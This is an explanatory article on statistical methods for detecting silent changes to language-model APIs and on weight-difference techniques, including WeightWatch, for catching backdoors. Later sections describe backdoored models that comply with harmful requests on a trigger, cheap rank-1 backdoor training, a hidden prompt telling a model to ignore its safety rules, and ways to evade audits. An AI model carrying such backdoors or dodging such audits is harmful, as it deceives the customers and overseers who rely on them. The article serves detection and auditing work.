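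Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Two tables in the paper give that total but differ on one of the eleven. One lists Replicate's Llama 3 70B as failing and Amazon's as passing, and the other lists the reverse. Both endpoints were close to the cutoff. In the combined results, the test rejected Amazon's in 58% of repetitions and Replicate's in 48%. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed clearly, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

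Failing the audit did not always mean giving worse answers. Meta's 32-bit Llama 3.1 8B solved 67% of the programming problems. Perplexity's, Groq's and Fireworks' versions all failed the audit, but Perplexity's solved 6%, Groq's 26% and Fireworks' 68%. The 16-bit version, which the audit accepted by definition, solved only 39%, so a service could match an approved reference and still perform very differently from the 32-bit model.

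For the smaller models, passing the audit was weak evidence that a model was unchanged. When Gao and colleagues ran the same audit on their own 8-bit copies, Llama 3 8B never failed and Llama 3.1 8B failed 12% of the time. All of Together's endpoints passed, although the company disclosed that it used quantization. (The paper declares that Liang is a co-founder of Together. The company did not see the results before publication.) The results are from the summer of 2024 and may not apply to what the companies run now.

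### When only some answers come from another model

Partial substitution of a cheaper model weakens these tests. If a share q of answers comes from the substitute, the customer sees a mixture:

Q = (1 − q)P + qA

where A is the substitute's distribution. With the definition of MMD above, the distance between P and this mixture is q² times the distance between P and A. A provider that diverts 20% of its traffic reduces the quantity that the tester is trying to measure to 4% of its full value, and the tester needs roughly 25 times as many answers to see it.

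Cai and colleagues found this loss of power when they mixed answers from large Llama models with answers from the models' 8-bit versions. Detection became much less reliable as the share of 8-bit answers fell. For smaller models, the power was below 20% even when every answer came from the quantized version. They also note that a provider could recognise an audit from signs such as repeated prompts, and the MMD test sends each prompt about ten times.

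Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt to the service only once and uses questions from real conversations. It also requires a trusted local copy of the model:

1. For each of 100 prompts, the tester gets one answer from the service and 100 from the local copy.
2. The local copy scores every answer by how surprising its tokens are. For each token, it finds the token's place in its own list of likely next tokens, takes the logarithm, and averages the results.
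3. The tester records where the service's answer ranks among the 100 local answers. A score higher than 93 of them has a rank of 0.93. Ties are broken at random.
4. If the two models are the same, all ranks are equally likely, so about a tenth of the prompts should fall between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. The tester uses a standard statistical test, the Cramér–von Mises test, to check for departures from this pattern.

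If the service's ranks bunch near 1, for example, its answers contain more tokens that the genuine model considers unlikely.

Zhu and colleagues compared the methods by averaging each test's power over substitution shares from zero to 100%, with 100 API calls per test. For a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B, the rank test averaged 39% and MMD 21%. For Llama 3.2 3B, they averaged 64% and 63%. On 8-bit versions of Gemma, both averaged about 5%, no better than raising alarms at random 5% of the time. Both were good at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules, with averages of 86% to 90% for the rank test and 75% to 82% for MMD. The rank test had an advantage because it also used 10,000 local answers and the local model's token probabilities.

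Among live services, the two methods gave different results for a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face. MMD flagged it in every trial, and the rank test in 19%. The service was omitting the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position and destroyed the matches that the MMD kernel counts. After the researchers restored the space, MMD flagged the service in only 21% of trials. Most customers wouldn't care about a missing space, so a tester should read some of the raw answers before accusing a provider of swapping the model.

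Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a provider who knew how it worked. Such a provider could use the genuine model for prompts likely to give unusual ranks.

### Testing one property, with a tolerance

With enough data, a test of whether P = Q can detect differences that no customer cares about, such as those that new GPUs or a missing space can cause. Gao and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by accepting two versions of each model. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) instead have the tester choose one property, such as how toxic the answers are, and check whether its distribution has moved by more than a tolerance, ε.

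The tester needs a program that scores each answer from 0 to 1 for a property such as toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the old and new score distributions is no greater than a tolerance ε. A new writing style won't trigger an alarm if toxicity stays the same, whereas a test of the full text might detect the style immediately. The narrower test also misses any change that the score doesn't measure. A toxicity test might have missed the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example.

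The distance comes from a small neural network that finds the clearest difference between the two sets of scores, and its units have no everyday meaning. Richter and colleagues therefore set the tolerance by measuring variation they considered acceptable. Changing the sampling settings of Llama 3 8B shifted its toxicity scores by a distance of 0.0038. With that as the tolerance, the test detected all five models they had fine-tuned from Llama on unrelated tasks, such as mathematics and translation, and a version trained to refuse less often. One of the five, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, had become more toxic than the version trained to refuse less, though a developer might not have thought to check it for toxicity.

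In another experiment, the tolerance was the change in translation quality from adding a few worked examples to the prompt. The test then compared Llama with Aya 23, which translates better, and detected the difference in nearly all runs after 100 samples. Since improvements can also trigger an alarm, someone still has to check whether the property has improved or deteriorated.

### Why daily tests need different statistics

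A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test. If someone runs an independent test every day for 30 days on a service that never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. In practice the tests often share one stored reference, so they aren't independent. If that reference happens to contain unusual answers, the tester may get false alarms day after day, and repeating the test with the same reference won't reveal the problem. Collecting more answers until the p-value drops below 5% also raises the false-alarm rate, because each check of the p-value is another chance for a false alarm.

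One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year of daily tests below 5%, the tester would raise an alarm only when a p-value fell below 0.014%. A permutation test with 1,000 shuffles can't measure a p-value that small, and the tester would miss many real changes with a threshold this strict. The tester also has to decide in advance how many tests to run.

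A sequential test lets the tester check the result after every answer and stop at any time. The version that Richter and colleagues use works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The tester starts with an imaginary bankroll of 1. Before each prompt, the neural network uses the earlier results to choose a function φ, which assigns a number to each possible score. The tester then scores the old model's answer, b, and the new model's answer, b′, and multiplies the bankroll by

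(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

Suppose ε is zero and φ gives 0.2 to a harmless answer and −0.2 to a toxic one. If the old model's answer is harmless and the new one's is toxic, the bankroll is multiplied by 1.4. In the opposite case, it is multiplied by 0.6, and if both answers are of the same kind, it doesn't change. When the models are identical, gains and losses are equally likely and the average factor is 1, so the bet is fair. If the new model has become more toxic, gains are more common than losses and the bankroll tends to grow. A positive ε makes every bet slightly worse, so the bankroll can be expected to grow only if the shift is large enough to make up for it.

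The tester raises the alarm when the bankroll reaches 20. Under a rule called Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 from 1 in a fair game is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. If it were higher, a player who stopped on reaching 20 would finish with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the whole series of checks. In the example, nine gains without a loss would raise the alarm, since 1.4^9 is 20.7.

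Richter and colleagues tested the method on three models whose safety training they had partly undone by fine-tuning. Even among the versions of Llama 3 8B closest to the original, it detected nearly 80% within 2,000 samples, and larger changes took fewer samples to detect. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% through 4,000 samples. They caution that the test isn't designed for backdoors and other changes that seldom appear on general prompts, and that nobody has a reliable score for some important properties, such as deception.

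Long-term monitoring is also difficult because the bankroll can shrink during months without a change. If it has fallen to 0.01 when the provider updates the model, it has to grow 2,000-fold before the alarm goes off. The tester can avoid this by restarting the test regularly, but each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which monitors live services over long periods. It regularly samples answers to a fixed set of prompts and compares them with earlier ones from the same endpoint, so it doesn't need the model's weights. Its measure, energy distance, resembles MMD but uses the distance between answers instead of their similarity. The system adds up the distances for all the prompts, gets a p-value from a permutation test, and combines p-values from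 successive rounds until there is enough evidence of a change. It uses the detected changes to divide an endpoint's history into stable periods. In controlled tests, it detected changes of model family, version, quantization and serving software. Leshin and colleagues also monitored one model at several providers. Its answers differed between providers and were more stable over time at some than at others.

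## How small a change can a cheap test detect in a live service?

Detecting the light fine-tuning in the earlier Canberra example took about 32,000 answers from each version. A tester who can see log probabilities needs far fewer, because the same change moves Canberra's log probability by 0.013. Suppose rounding makes the reported value vary from request to request with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the tester averages ten requests before the change and ten after it, the difference between the two averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.0045 from chance alone. A shift of 0.013 is about three times that, so 20 requests in total would usually be enough.

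### One letter in, one token out

Chauvin and colleagues turned this idea into a monitoring method, log-probability tracking, in December 2025. The tester sends the letter "x", asks for one token of output and saves the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Providers return between 5 and 20 of them. To compare two sets of N responses, the tester then does the following:

1. List every token that appears in any response. If a token is missing from one response, give it the lowest log probability in that response, since its true value can't be higher.
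2. Average each token's log probability within each set.
3. Compute the average gap between the two sets, S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i − b̄_i|, where n is the number of tokens on the list and ā_i and b̄_i are the two averages for token i.
4. Get a p-value for S from a permutation test.

Suppose the log probabilities of three tokens averaged −0.50, −1.50 and −2.80 last week and −0.53, −1.44 and −2.77 today. The gaps are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.03, so S, the average gap, is 0.04. The permutation test shows whether 0.04 is unusual for this service. The log probabilities that GPT-4.1 gave for "x" over two weeks in August 2025, for example, fluctuated around steady averages.

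The prompt "x" works even though it is unrelated to most changes a tester might worry about, because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter weights throughout the model, which shifts the output at least slightly on almost any prompt. Chauvin and colleagues compared 16 prompts, and the longest, at 33 tokens, improved the AUC by only about 0.01 over the shortest.

A test that uses the letter "x" as its prompt can't detect a change that affects only certain subjects, such as the hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5. Because it examines only the first token of the answer, it also misses changes that appear later. For example, a provider could shorten its answers at busy times by making the token that ends an answer more likely later in the text. The test would also miss a change in the default temperature, because log probabilities describe the model at temperature 1 whatever the setting.

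### The TinyChange benchmark

To measure how small a change a test can find, the same researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some versions were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with or without LoRA, using one example per step. Others had a share of their weights removed, from about one in a thousand to all of them, or random noise added to every weight. The fine-tuning examples are real conversations between users and GPT-4, chosen because they resemble what the models already produce, which makes the resulting changes hard to detect.

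The experiment applied the benchmark to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. It compared log-probability tracking with two other methods, Gao and colleagues' Model Equality Testing and an exam of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. Each method used ten samples per prompt from each version of a model.

| Method | Average AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
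| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra exam | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking's lead over the exam in accuracy is uncertain because their intervals overlap, but it is clearly cheaper, by a factor of more than 2,000. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one sample of each prompt per hour, so collecting ten new samples of each takes ten hours. Collecting ten every hour would raise the cost of log-probability tracking to only about $1.40 a year.

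Log-probability tracking's advantage in sensitivity was clearest when the researchers removed weights. It reached an AUC of 0.9 with about one weight in a thousand removed, while the exam needed one in 16 removed and Model Equality Testing needed half. Log-probability tracking also reliably detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

All three methods struggled with LoRA. The researchers' explanation is that LoRA moved the weights much less. They measured the distance between a small Qwen model and its fine-tuned versions:

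| Fine-tuning steps | LoRA | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000043 | 0.000013 |
| 16 | 0.000000095 | 0.00013 |
| 256 | 0.000014 | 0.0035 |

LoRA needed 256 steps to move the model as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning did. A low-rank matrix can reproduce only part of a full update, so the best low-rank copy is always smaller than the original. The settings probably also widened the gap, because both kinds of fine-tuning used the same very low learning rate (the size of each adjustment), and people usually train LoRA with a higher one. A LoRA update strong enough to give a model new behaviour would probably be easier to detect than the updates tested.

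TinyChange doesn't include quantized models, edited system prompts or misrouted traffic, so its scores are weak evidence of how often a test would catch those changes. The researchers simulated noise by mixing their prompts with random requests so that the batches varied, but a live service may add more noise by moving a customer between different kinds of hardware.

### Four months of hourly requests

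The low cost allowed Chauvin and colleagues to send "x" to 189 endpoints run by ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025, collecting over 1.7 million responses. They had no confirmed record of when the models had really changed, so they chose a cautious alarm rule. They computed S between each 24-hour period and the one before it, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

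This rule found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two of the 37 were on free endpoints whose paid versions changed as well, so the number of separate events may be slightly lower. The endpoints together provided 42.8 years of observation, which works out at 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. The rates varied a lot between providers, as these six show:

| Provider | Endpoints | Years of observation, all endpoints together | Suspected changes |
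|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |

All but three of the changes affected open-weight models. The published weights of these models don't change, but the company serving them can change everything else, so the service can be less stable than customers might expect.

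The alarm rule was far less sensitive than the laboratory test. S would be 1.0 if every token on the list became 2.7 times more or less likely, whereas the log probability in the earlier Canberra example moved by 0.013. The count of 37 therefore leaves out any small changes, and OpenAI's count of zero rules out only large, lasting changes in the answer to "x".

The rule would also miss most faults that affect a small share of traffic. If a share q of requests goes to a different model, S is only q times the gap between the two models. Even in the worst hour of the Sonnet 4 misrouting, when q was 16%, the two versions' log probabilities would have had to differ by more than 6 on average to trigger this alarm. A three-hour fault is similarly hard to detect, because it affects only three of the 24 samples in a window.

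Providers can make this kind of monitoring harder. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began to reject requests made through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, although its own API still accepted them. A provider could also hide a change by recognising the one-letter prompt and returning stored values. The tester would then need a longer and more varied set of prompts.

### Why near-ties react to tiny changes

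Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues published a second method for those in 2026, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which needs only the first token of each answer. It relies on Border Inputs, the prompts mentioned earlier whose most likely first tokens are tied or almost tied.

Their analysis starts with a signal-to-noise ratio for one prompt. The signal is how far a small change in the weights moves the token probabilities, and the noise is the randomness of sampling:

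SNR² = (1/T²) · hᵀ J_zᵀ Σ(p) J_z h

Here T is the temperature, h is the direction in which the weights change, and J_z is a matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each logit. J_z h is therefore the list of changes in the logits. The matrix Σ(p), which is diag(p) − ppᵀ, turns that list into a variance, with each token weighted by its probability p. If the vocabulary had two tokens, the formula would reduce to

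SNR² = p(1 − p)d² / T²

where d is how much more one logit moves than the other.

The phase-transition theorem describes what happens as the temperature approaches zero. Let k be the number of tokens that share the highest logit:

- If k = 1, SNR² → 0.
- If k ≥ 2, SNR² → ∞ for almost every direction h.

When one token leads by a logit gap g, the runner-up's probability shrinks roughly like exp(−g/T) as the temperature T falls, which outweighs the growth of 1/T². Two tied tokens each keep a probability of one half however low the temperature goes, so no shrinking probability offsets that growth. This doesn't apply to changes that move all the tied logits by exactly the same amount, because they leave the tie intact.

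The next table shows the effect of a change that raises one logit by 0.01. The request counts assume a tied prompt, an 80% chance of detection, a 5% false-alarm rate and an ideal tester who already knows the probabilities before and after the change. A real tester would need more requests.

| Temperature | Token tied for first | Requests needed | Token trailing by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | About 247,000 | 26.9% → 27.1% |
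| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | About 2,500 | 0.0045% → 0.0050% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | About 25 | Practically zero before and after |

### Finding Border Inputs

Chauvin and colleagues found many exact ties between logits, although these should almost never occur if logits can take any value. They attribute the ties to rounding and nondeterminism. If the same prompt gives two different first tokens at temperature zero, tiny numerical differences between requests have probably changed which token had the highest logit. On a service that had removed these differences, as Thinking Machines did in its experiment, a search at temperature zero would therefore find no Border Inputs, and the tester would have to use a slightly higher temperature.

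To find Border Inputs, the tester sends thousands of one-token prompts, each three times at temperature zero, and keeps those that give more than one first token. Three samples will miss a prompt with two equally likely tokens a quarter of the time, but trying more prompts takes fewer requests than sampling each one more often. If one prompt in a hundred is a Border Input, finding each one takes about 400 requests with three samples per prompt and about 456 with four. The tester then samples each Border Input 50 times to record its reference.

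The later checks are harder to interpret because they use so few samples. If nothing has changed and two tokens are tied, say "The" and "I", three new samples will all be the same token with probability 0.25, because the second and third each have a one-in-two chance of matching the first. For ten samples, the probability is about 0.002. An alarm that went off whenever one of the two tokens failed to appear would therefore be false in a quarter of three-sample checks on an unchanged model.

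Using several prompts helps if the tester combines their results properly. With five such prompts and three samples each, at least one prompt would give three identical answers in 76% of checks on an unchanged model, but all five would do so in only 0.1%. B3IT therefore computes the total variation distance for each prompt, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new answer frequencies, and averages it over the prompts. Three identical answers to a tied prompt give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. More prompts also work better than more samples of one prompt. In the researchers' tests, five prompts sampled ten times each outperformed one prompt sampled 50 times.

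B3IT was tested on nine models with up to 9 billion parameters, using a version of TinyChange extended with even smaller changes. Depending on the model, between 0.5% and 6% of the one-token prompts tested were Border Inputs. With five prompts and three samples per prompt, B3IT had an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing at temperature zero had an AUC of only 0.61 at the same cost, and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT still had an AUC of 0.87 when the change was a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

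The $2.20 covers a complete check of 15 requests every hour, while the $0.14 for log-probability tracking covers one request, so the two methods cost about the same per request. Log-probability tracking was still slightly more accurate in the 2026 comparison, so it is the better choice where the service returns log probabilities.

### Where the search fails

The researchers looked for Border Inputs on 131 endpoints, mostly cheap ones, from 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts and on 76% after 2,000. Adding endpoints that only answer after some reasoning raised the figure to 78%.

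Reasoning is a problem because the model's first token belongs to the reasoning, not the answer. If the service shows the reasoning, the tester can use its first word, but must pay for extra tokens. The method couldn't work on two Amazon endpoints that hid the reasoning. It also depends on a low temperature, so it doesn't suit services that don't let customers set one, such as Claude Opus 4.7 on OpenRouter.

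Results can differ even between two hosts of one model. In an earlier search, the researchers found dozens of Border Inputs on Anthropic's own endpoint for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but none on Amazon's after nearly 15,000 requests. Overall, a Border Input on one endpoint had 2.4 times the usual odds of being one on another endpoint with the same model. When the models differed, the odds were almost unaffected. Such differences are expected from prompts that react to the smallest change, but they mean a tester needs a new set for each service. Leshin and colleagues note that the tester may also need to search again after each detected change, because the old ties may be gone.

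In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin reports that the number of requests needed to find a Border Input approaches a limit as testers lower the temperature toward zero, but many services depart from that limit at exactly zero. He can't fully explain this result. Providers may have special code for a temperature of zero. A tester who records the reference at zero should not expect the same results from later checks at 0.0001.

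### Eight changes in 23 days

In the second field study, Chauvin and colleagues ran one check a day for 23 days on each of 53 endpoints where they had found Border Inputs. Hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, and daily checks about $0.02.

They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. If the requests are independent, the chance that an unchanged service with five tied prompts gives identical answers to all five on four particular days in a row is about one in a trillion, so the rule protects well against unlucky samples. But it can't identify a change until four days after it happens, and it misses any change that lasts less than four days, such as the 16 hours of outdated Grok instructions.

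Eight endpoints met the condition, and a public record explains one of them. On January 29, 2026, Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with about twice as many parameters. The company announced this in its changelog, but a program that kept using the old name would have received the new model's answers without any error. Together AI says in its documentation that it doesn't redirect customers automatically when style, verbosity or the best way to write prompts changes materially, and it lists this redirect as an upgrade within the same lineage. B3IT can show that the answers to a few one-token prompts changed, but not whether the new model behaves differently enough to break a customer's application.

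Two other changes, both to DeepSeek-V3-0324, happened at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had announced on January 23 that it was redirecting the same model to DeepSeek-V3.1. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two companies may have done something similar, but this is a guess based on timing, and neither company's records support it.

The remaining changes have no public explanation, and nobody has confirmed any of the 37 from 2025. Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July of that year. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The alarm rules were strict, so the statistical evidence that something changed is strong in most of these cases, but it isn't evidence of quantization, a secret swap or bad faith.

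### What an alarm can mean

A detected change can have an ordinary cause. In December 2025, Stability Monitor, a system built by Leshin and colleagues, flagged a change in a model hosted by Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier.

One of the 37 suspected changes looks even less important. On a small Llama-based model at Chutes, the text of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think the provider had changed how it converts tokens to text. Their test matches tokens by text, so it treated the renamed tokens as new ones and recorded a large shift.

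Some services vary so much that it isn't useful to look for a single change. When Leshin and colleagues monitored the Kimi K2 model at several providers in November 2025, nearly every new set of samples from DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. DeepInfra might have been changing its service constantly, or it might have been spreading requests over servers that gave slightly different answers, and the alarms alone aren't enough to tell which.

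Stability Monitor is more expensive than the one-token methods because it sends 800 short requests for each set of samples, but it uses the same prompts for every model and doesn't need a new search after a change. In its controlled tests, most changes triggered an alarm at the next hourly check, but lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect.

Identifying the cause of an alarm requires more assumptions. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models. The test repeatedly prompts a relay and the developer's own endpoint to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colors, then compares how often each picks each option. An audit takes 250 requests to the relay and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models priced in the paper. If the two endpoints differ,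 the method looks for the known model, or the mixture of two, that best explains the relay's answers. For example, if the genuine model picks 7 in 60% of its answers and a cheaper model does so in 10%, a rate of 35% from the relay would fit an even split of requests between the two.

A hidden system prompt could produce it too. When Miao and colleagues changed the settings without changing the model, their test sometimes rejected the endpoint, for some models even after a minor change. They conclude that a purely black-box comparison can't tell a swapped model from added tools, retrieved documents or other changes in the serving software. The mixture estimate is useful only if the auditor already has good reason to suspect a swap and has samples from the right substitute. Their evidence that the estimate works comes from simulations based on stored answers, not from relays caught mixing models.

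Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their cheap tests to decide when to run more thorough ones. A customer who gets an alarm could run a larger set of canary prompts drawn from its own work the same day and compare the scores with the stored reference. If the scores haven't changed, the customer can record the date and start a new reference. Chauvin and colleagues also ask providers to return log probabilities, at least for open-weight models, where providers have little to lose by doing so.

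## What does subtracting the old weights from the new ones reveal?

Someone who holds both versions of a model doesn't have to infer a change from the answers. They can subtract the old weights from the new ones, which gives the weight difference for each matrix:

ΔW = W_new − W_reference

Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives ΔW, which shows which matrices differ, by how much and in what pattern, while comparing hashes shows only whether two files differ. ΔW also gives the direct effect of the change on a layer, because the layer's output changes by ΔW·a for the same incoming activation a.

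Subtracting the weights, like hashing them, can't reveal a change elsewhere in the deployed system, such as an edited system prompt.

### Where the model changed, and by how much

The usual measure of size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Take a small example with two rows and two columns:

ΔW = [[0.3, 0.4], [0, 0]]

The norm of the difference matrix is √(0.09 + 0.16), or 0.5. Dividing it by the norm of the reference matrix gives the relative change, which makes it easier to compare matrices of different sizes. Doing this for every matrix shows how much each one changed in the update. The relative change may be exactly zero for some matrices, for instance because the developer froze those layers during fine-tuning.

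In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) drew such maps for 100 LoRA versions of the 36-layer Qwen3-4B. The versions had changed more in the later half of the network, which agrees with earlier research on fine-tuning. The detailed pattern varied between versions, and no single place held the change in all of them. An investigator can therefore use a map to decide where to look, but can't learn from it what the model has learned.

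The rank of ΔW is the number of independent directions in which it can move the output. The ΔW in the example has rank 1 because it changes only the first coordinate of the output. A rank-8 LoRA update gives each matrix a ΔW of rank at most 8, while full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can produce a ΔW of rank 4,096. A low rank throughout the model is therefore good evidence that someone used LoRA, even if they published only the merged weights.

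### Why size is a poor guide to effect

A large ΔW can leave every answer unchanged. If someone swaps two neurons inside a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the model computes the same function as before, but many entries in the file have moved and the norm of ΔW may be large. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) mentions this kind of shuffling as a way for an attacker to defeat a comparison of weights, although the unusually large difference would itself be a clue.

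A change that takes few numbers to write down can also matter a great deal. A rank-1 LoRA update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes only 8,192 numbers. Goel and colleagues used rank-1 updates to plant backdoors. One model answered normally unless a message began with a certain code, which made it work references to American basketball into its answers. Training such an update for Qwen3-4B took about 29 seconds on one GPU.

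Two changes with the same norm can also differ greatly in how much they can move the output, which a report listing only the norms would miss. If rounding adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.0001 to every weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the norm of the errors is about 0.41. Because the errors are spread across thousands of unrelated directions, no input of length 1 moves the output by more than about 0.013. A rank-1 change with the same norm moves the output by 0.41, or 32 times as much, when an input of length 1 points in the one direction that the change amplifies.

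### What has to match before anyone can subtract

To be subtracted, the two models' weights must come from the same architecture, with matrices of the same shape and neurons in the same order. When Together AI redirected requests from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to one with about twice as many parameters, nobody could have computed ΔW, even with both sets of weights.

The reference also has to be trustworthy, because a backdoor present in both versions cancels out. It should normally be the version immediately before the update being investigated. If the reference is older, ΔW contains every change made since, and subtraction can't separate them. It also can't separate changes that a developer combines in one update, as in the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

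Finally, the two files should store numbers with comparable precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, rounding can shift a weight of 0.02 by up to 0.00006. Light fine-tuning may change weights by less than that, so saving the file in bfloat16 can erase the changes. Subtracting a full-precision reference from a quantized model also causes a problem, because it gives a ΔW full of rounding errors. In the example above, these errors would hide a rank-1 change with a norm of 0.01, because rounding alone produces a push of 0.013.

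Since subtraction needs both sets of weights, customers of closed models can't use it.

### Splitting the difference into directions

Singular value decomposition, or SVD, separates a matrix into simple parts and ranks them by strength. It writes the weight difference as

ΔW = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each part has an input direction v_i, an output direction u_i and a strength σ_i, called a singular value. The directions have length 1, and the input directions are at right angles to each other, as are the output directions. Each part multiplies the activation's component along v_i by σ_i, then adds u_i, scaled by the result, to the output.

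The small example has only one part:

- The singular value is 0.5.
- The input direction is (0.6, 0.8).
- The output direction is (1, 0).

An activation of (0.6, 0.8) changes the output by (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8, 0), which is (0.5, 0). An activation of (0.8, −0.6) changes it by (0.3 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.6, 0), which is (0, 0). If a tester's prompts produced only activations along (0.8, −0.6), this layer's output would be the same before and after the update.

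The rank is the number of singular values above zero, and the squares of the singular values add up to the square of the norm. Rounding leaves few of them exactly zero, so a merged LoRA update of rank 8 would typically produce eight clearly larger values followed by many tiny ones.

There is a reason to expect a backdoor to leave a strong direction. Zhong and Raghunathan consider a matrix that training adjusts repeatedly on one fixed input v. Each step changes the matrix by −η·g·vᵀ, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The values of g can differ from step to step, but v is always the same, so the total change is

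ΔW = −η (Σ_t g_t) vᵀ

and its rank is 1 however long the training lasts. With η = 0.5, v = (0.6, 0.8) and a single step with g = (−1, 0), the result is exactly the ΔW in the example. Real backdoor training uses many prompts, and the activations change as earlier layers learn. But all the poisoned prompts contain the trigger, so a similar component keeps coming back, and its effect can build up in a few directions.

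### Monitoring the new directions with WeightWatch

Zhong and Raghunathan turned this idea into WeightWatch, a method that flags inputs which make unusual use of what a model learned in fine-tuning. It needs no examples of the bad behaviour. It works as follows:

1. In each layer, subtract the reference from two matrices: the output matrix of the attention block, which moves information between tokens, and the output matrix of the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both write directly into the activation that the next layer receives.
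2. Apply SVD to each difference and keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the new model. At every token, compute the cosine similarity between the activation and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values. This step is the calibration.
4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside a recorded range by more than 0.01.

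Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. The activation (3, 4) has length 5, so its cosine similarity with the output direction (1, 0) is 3/5, or 0.6. If ordinary conversations had produced values between −0.2 and 0.5, WeightWatch would flag 0.6 because it falls outside that range.

For the backdoor tests, the researchers used 50,000 conversations from the public chat collections WildChat and UltraChat. They kept separate ranges for users' text and the model's text, and left out the last three layers to avoid numerical problems. On a Llama model with 32 layers, they had 1,160 directions to watch.

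As with the baseline runs of a canary set, more calibration data means fewer false alarms. After n − 1 calibration conversations, the next ordinary conversation has at most a 1-in-n chance of landing below a direction's range and at most a 1-in-n chance of landing above it. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. About 45,000 calibration conversations and two ranges per direction would put this upper bound near 10%. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because the same few odd conversations set the extremes for many directions.

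This argument depends on future traffic resembling the calibration data. On prompts from a different chat collection, the rate reached 1.3% for one model. Even at 0.6%, a service that handles a million conversations a day would flag 6,000 of them, so its operator would need a further check before blocking anything.

### How well it caught backdoors

All the backdoored models in the tests would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. They fall into three groups: five published LoRA models, a set of models that Zhong and Raghunathan fully fine-tuned themselves, and five models from a 2024 competition, whose makers had poisoned the human feedback used in training. The next table uses figures from the latest version of the paper to show the share of harmful requests containing a trigger that WeightWatch had flagged by the end of the model's answer.

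| Backdoored models | Trigger | Flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 0.59% |
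| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned feedback (five models) | A different phrase for each | 99–100% | 0.50–0.84% |

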